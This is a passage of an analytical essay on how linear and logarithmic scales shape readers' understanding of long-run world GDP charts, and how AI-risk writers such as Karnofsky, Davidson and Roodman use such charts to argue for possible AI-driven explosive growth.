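In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 Americans the rise in US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. They randomly assigned each person a linear or a logarithmic graph and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. According to their blog post, *The public doesn’t understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% answered correctly with the linear graph and 41% with the logarithmic one. Both groups were about equally confident.

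The gap was wider on a similar question about an invented disease. The coefficients Romano and colleagues report imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. Ten per cent is worse than guessing, so most people in the logarithmic group were probably reading distances on the axis as amounts. Someone who reads a logarithmic GDP chart this way would conclude that the world economy grew more between the years 1 and 1800 than between 1950 and 2000.

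The evidence that the scale changes people's opinions is weaker. Romano and colleagues found differences in support for closing businesses and wearing masks, but only after controlling for answers to other questions, including how worried people were and whether they had understood the graph. Without these controls, they found no significant difference on any policy question. The scale could itself have affected the answers they controlled for, which makes the adjusted results hard to interpret.

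That fits the results of Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. They divided 2,500 Canadians into groups that saw a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. The three groups showed similar support for staying at home and had similar expectations of how long restrictions would last. But 54% of respondents gave the policy the maximum score of 10, which left little room for a graph to raise support. The researchers also suggest that people had already made up their minds or had seen many such graphs. Opinions about economic history may be less settled.

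A reader of the blog post complained that the comprehension questions favoured linear graphs because they were all about changes over roughly a week. Romano and colleagues conceded that other questions might give other results. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), an experiment with 95 students in Vilnius, supports this. When asked to read a value off an invented COVID graph, 86% of students succeeded with the linear axis and 42% with the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic axis, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, where the value is about 300, but many students said 500. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic axis and 60% with the linear one.

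Computer science students did no better at first than language students. Two slides of explanation then raised the computer science students' score on the halfway question from 35% to 89%, but the language students' score only from 50% to 58%. A note explaining the axis may therefore help some readers much more than others. *Beyond Log Scales* (2025), a paper on bar charts, questions whether logarithmic scales should be used for the general public at all. It cites research suggesting that people sort large numbers into millions and billions and reason linearly within each group.

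The range of a linear axis also matters. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated most when the axis was linear and ran to 10,000, far above the cases so far. On logarithmic axes the range made no difference, and estimates were close to correct for the slowest-growing epidemic. Long-run GDP charts with a linear axis are an extreme case of the same problem, because the axis has to reach today's GDP, which is far above the values for most of history.

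The experiment most relevant to spotting acceleration is in Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024), *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*. The researchers showed 311 people sets of 20 small graphs of simulated data and asked which one looked different. One graph in each set curved more or less than the rest. People found it 47% of the time on linear axes and 65% on logarithmic ones. Logarithmic axes helped most when the differences were subtle, but linear axes worked better when a moderately curved graph was among nearly straight ones. Someone looking at a single line of world GDP has a harder task because there are no other graphs to compare it with.

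## How did the charts enter AI-risk writing, and what do they support there?

Writers on advanced AI use charts of long-run growth mainly to argue that very fast economic change is less far-fetched than it sounds. Some reprint Roser's chart, and others draw similar ones from DeLong's or Maddison's figures.

### Roser's chart

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with the 2017 version of the chart on a linear axis. An arrow leads from the present, at the top of the curve, to a speech bubble with the words "My life is normal, and nothing weird ever happens". The joke is that people today think the pace of growth is normal, though almost nobody before 1800 experienced growth that fast.

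The article bases its case for faster growth on three feedback loops rather than on the chart. AI systems could improve their own algorithms, earn money that pays for more chips, and run robots that build more robots. Near the end, the article cites past growth rates to answer the objection that all this is far outside the historical norm. Growth was virtually zero before agriculture, perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and over 1% from the Industrial Revolution onward. This answer depends on the growth rate itself having risen, which a linear plot cannot show. The article's text description of the chart calls the rise since 1800 "exponential growth", which would mean a constant rate.

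Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* is a blog essay by someone who usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects. It links to the current version of the chart and calls growth "hyper-exponential", but it mainly argues that the world now produces far more than people need to live on, and that much of the surplus pays for new technology, including AI data centres.

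A linear axis suits that point, but total output is a poor measure of surplus because it also rises when more people live at subsistence. Subtracting Maddison's subsistence level of $400 a head from DeLong's series that excludes new goods gives an estimated surplus of about $290 billion in 1800 and $36 trillion in 2000. That is a 120-fold increase, while total output rose 59-fold, so the surplus estimate supports the essay's claim more strongly than its chart does.

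Davidson uses two charts from Our World in Data, both on logarithmic axes, to contrast steady income growth in the leading economies with accelerating world output. He treats the charts as support for two conflicting forecasts and puts some weight on each.

### Similar charts from other data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a linear plot of long-run world GDP, drawn from several sets of estimates, in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He added that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not have to depend on fitting curves to past growth.

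AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's series without new goods, plus one figure for 2013. It plots the economy's doubling time against its size, so the shape of the curve does not depend on which date counts as "the present". In these data, each doubling of world output came with an increase in the growth rate to about 1.4 to 1.7 times its previous level. If that relation continued, an economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinite output in about 200 years. AI Impacts notes that growth has fallen far behind this trend over the last half-century.

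Karnofsky's 2021 blog post *This Can't Go On* sets two charts side by side. The first starts in 1950 and shows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a dotted line extends it into the future. The second starts in 5000 BC, and its line steepens until it is almost vertical. Several dotted lines extend it to stagnation, explosion or collapse. Both charts use the same data, from Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, calls his projections rough and "meant to be visually suggestive".

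### The modest argument

Most of these writers argue that people shouldn't dismiss a further acceleration in growth from AI merely because it would be unfamiliar. They note that growth has sped up before and that today's rate is far above the rate for most of history.

The first two steps hold however poor the early data are. The third, which Davidson calls the "ignorance story", is a claim about the burden of proof. He argues that if we do not understand why growth rose, we should not rule out its rising again, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to settle the matter. This seems right, but it gives no date, size or probability for the next acceleration, and no reason to expect AI to cause it.

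Karnofsky adds that present growth cannot last. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its current size in 8,200 years, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. This is a good argument against growth continuing forever, but it is little help in predicting this century, because a rate that could last another 8,000 years could easily last another hundred.

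### Roodman's extrapolation

Roodman fitted a curve to past world output. His series starts in 10,000 BC, when he estimates output at $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 each), and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He took incomes from Maddison and most early population figures from McEvedy and Jones, as he explains in the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

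He rejected DeLong's method of inferring income from population growth, because DeLong had measured the relation in a period when the Malthusian economy was breaking down. His own way of filling gaps has a similar weakness. It assumes income rose and fell with population, so his estimates of average income drop slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

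In Roodman's model, the growth rate g depends on the level of output Y, with random shocks added:

- g = s × Y^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Without the shocks, the equation implies that output becomes infinite in some year E, and that the growth rate in any earlier year t is:

- g(t) = 1 / (B × (E − t))

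His median estimate for E is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of explosive growth (above 30%) is 2043.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the model leaves something out and that the world economy is less stable than it looks. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He also recalls a warning from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

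Roodman's forecast implies faster recent growth than actually occurred. With E at 2047, his formula gives growth of 6.5% for 2019, about twice the average since 1990. If we keep his B but start from growth of 3.2% in 2025, the date of infinite output moves to about 2082. In his tests, he fitted the model only to data from before each date. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and all four values since 1990 were low. Random shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in one direction.

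### Why AI might restart the acceleration

Davidson offers a reason for the old pattern to resume, which a fitted curve does not. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Ideas have a special role because any number of people can use the same one at once.

Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output on its own, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises by four units, from 2 to 6. Every input has tripled, and output grows ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

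Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. More output no longer led to more people, and Davidson argues that this is why growth stopped accelerating. 80,000 Hours gives the same explanation for the last century of steady growth. AI systems that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the feedback loop, because more output would pay for more AI systems.

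On this account, the long-run data show what may happen when output can be used to add workers, but not whether AI will be able to do the work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also starts from the premise that AI can substitute for labour and that people can keep adding more of it. Most of the review examines possible obstacles, such as tasks that are hard to automate, regulation, and a preference for things made by humans.

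In a blog post for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because his preferred theory predicts that without such AI, economic growth will slow as population growth falls.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

A reader of the Second Thoughts essay commented that Roser's chart looks "piecewise exponential" on a logarithmic axis, and like a single straight line since 1950. The comment is right about recent decades, when growth has if anything slowed. The straight stretches before 1820 are weaker evidence of constant growth, because the chart has only five values for those years, and a line drawn between any two distant points on a logarithmic axis looks like constant growth. The reader's main point was that output eventually passing any limit is very different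 from its doing so by 2050, and that still holds.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, formalised the idea of separate stretches. In the May 2000 revision, he took DeLong's preferred series, replaced the population figures before 10,000 BC, and fitted three periods of exponential growth. World output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, the doubling time is approaching 6.3 years. The average error of this fit was 1.7%. The best smooth curve of the kind that reaches infinity had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

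This is an objection to smooth acceleration, but it makes a future speed-up look more dramatic. If the next jump in speed were as large as one of the earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's alternative version, with four periods, gives a doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The width of that range suggests that we can learn little about the next jump from a handful of past ones. Since he wrote, growth has not moved towards his industrial rate of about 12% a year.

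In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the early data can support a smooth curve. He reports that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. After looking at several other datasets, including archaeological ones, he found almost nothing to suggest that the Industrial Revolution continued a long-standing acceleration, and a single transition fits the data at least as well.

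In the longest reply, a commenter accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argues that the better data after 1500 show growth rising over several centuries, which three separate exponentials fit badly. The commenter also thinks a continuous process is the simpler assumption because it needs fewer parameters. Another commenter finds that only mildly persuasive, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions have specific causes that a smooth curve leaves out. Davidson adds that the rise from 1500 to 1900 could be one slow step.

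Some evidence for the loop between people and ideas does not depend on these curves. Davidson cites Kremer's comparison of five regions that were long isolated from one another. Their order by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BC. Chance would produce such a match once in 120 times. However, Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the ranking.

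Karnofsky replied to Garfinkel in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. The dispute matters much more for Roodman's forecast, which depends on a continuous pattern, than for the modest argument, which requires only one past acceleration.

### A century of steady growth

The best reason to expect no sudden change is that growth at the economic frontier has been steady for so long. The Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* dates the end of the old pattern to 1960, the year of von Foerster's paper, because world population left its accelerating path in 1961. In an expert survey that Davidson cites, the average forecast for growth in income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. But the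 organisers had shown the experts growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and given them no information about advanced AI, so the experts were forecasting from something like Karnofsky's shorter chart.

The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating, but it is harder to explain why growth stayed so constant. Davidson thinks the most likely explanation is that each advance takes more research than the last, so a growing number of researchers has produced only steady growth. Roodman points out a problem for theories that rely on population. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same pace. If a rising share of people in research made up the difference, the steady period must eventually end, because that share cannot rise forever.

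*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Wynne and Derr, starts from the record of steady growth. Its chart shows US GDP per person since 1870 on a logarithmic axis, with four possible paths to 2050. One continues the 1.9% trend. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would leave income about 3% higher. In the third, a "benign" singularity, income shoots upward, and in the fourth, human extinction, it falls almost to zero.

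Explosive growth would break sharply from the nearly straight line of the past 150 years on this chart, but would continue an existing bend on Karnofsky's longer one. Both charts have logarithmic axes, so the contrast comes from their different starting dates and from the fact that this one shows US income per person while Karnofsky's shows total world output.

80,000 Hours and Second Thoughts both reprint the Dallas chart. 80,000 Hours reads too much into it by presenting it as a sign that economists are beginning to take explosive growth seriously. Wynne and Derr call the two extreme paths hypothetical, see little evidence for either, and find the small-boost scenario more reasonable.

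### Roser's own essays on AI

Roser has also written about AI, but he argues from timelines of technology instead of the GDP chart. In his December 2022 Our World in Data article, *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, he presents AI as a possible third transformation after the agricultural and industrial revolutions. An endnote cites Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who defines AI as transformative if it raises growth in world output to 20% to 30% a year. Roser finds change on the scale of the two earlier revolutions plausible but does not forecast growth.

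Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) has a timeline that starts as a spiral, in which each turn covers 200,000 years. Twelve turns separate the first stone tools from the control of fire. Roser unrolled the spiral for the last 12,000 years and stretched the line again from 1800, because an evenly spaced timeline would be almost empty until the end. He argues that AI could speed up innovation itself and bring decades of change within a year.

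The timeline avoids the problems of estimating ancient GDP, but it depends on which inventions Roser chose to include. Karnofsky's evidence from Isaac Asimov's history of science and discovery has the same limitation. In that book, 553 of 654 pages cover the years after 1500, and Karnofsky concedes that such works may favour the recent past.

### Recent growth and scenarios to 2030

Measured growth is still far from these thresholds. World output grew by about 3.2% a year from 1990 to 2025 and would have to grow more than nine times as fast to reach 30%.

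In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) set out three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. That would double output in five years, but it is half the rate that Davidson calls explosive. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, although other shocks could hide the early signs.
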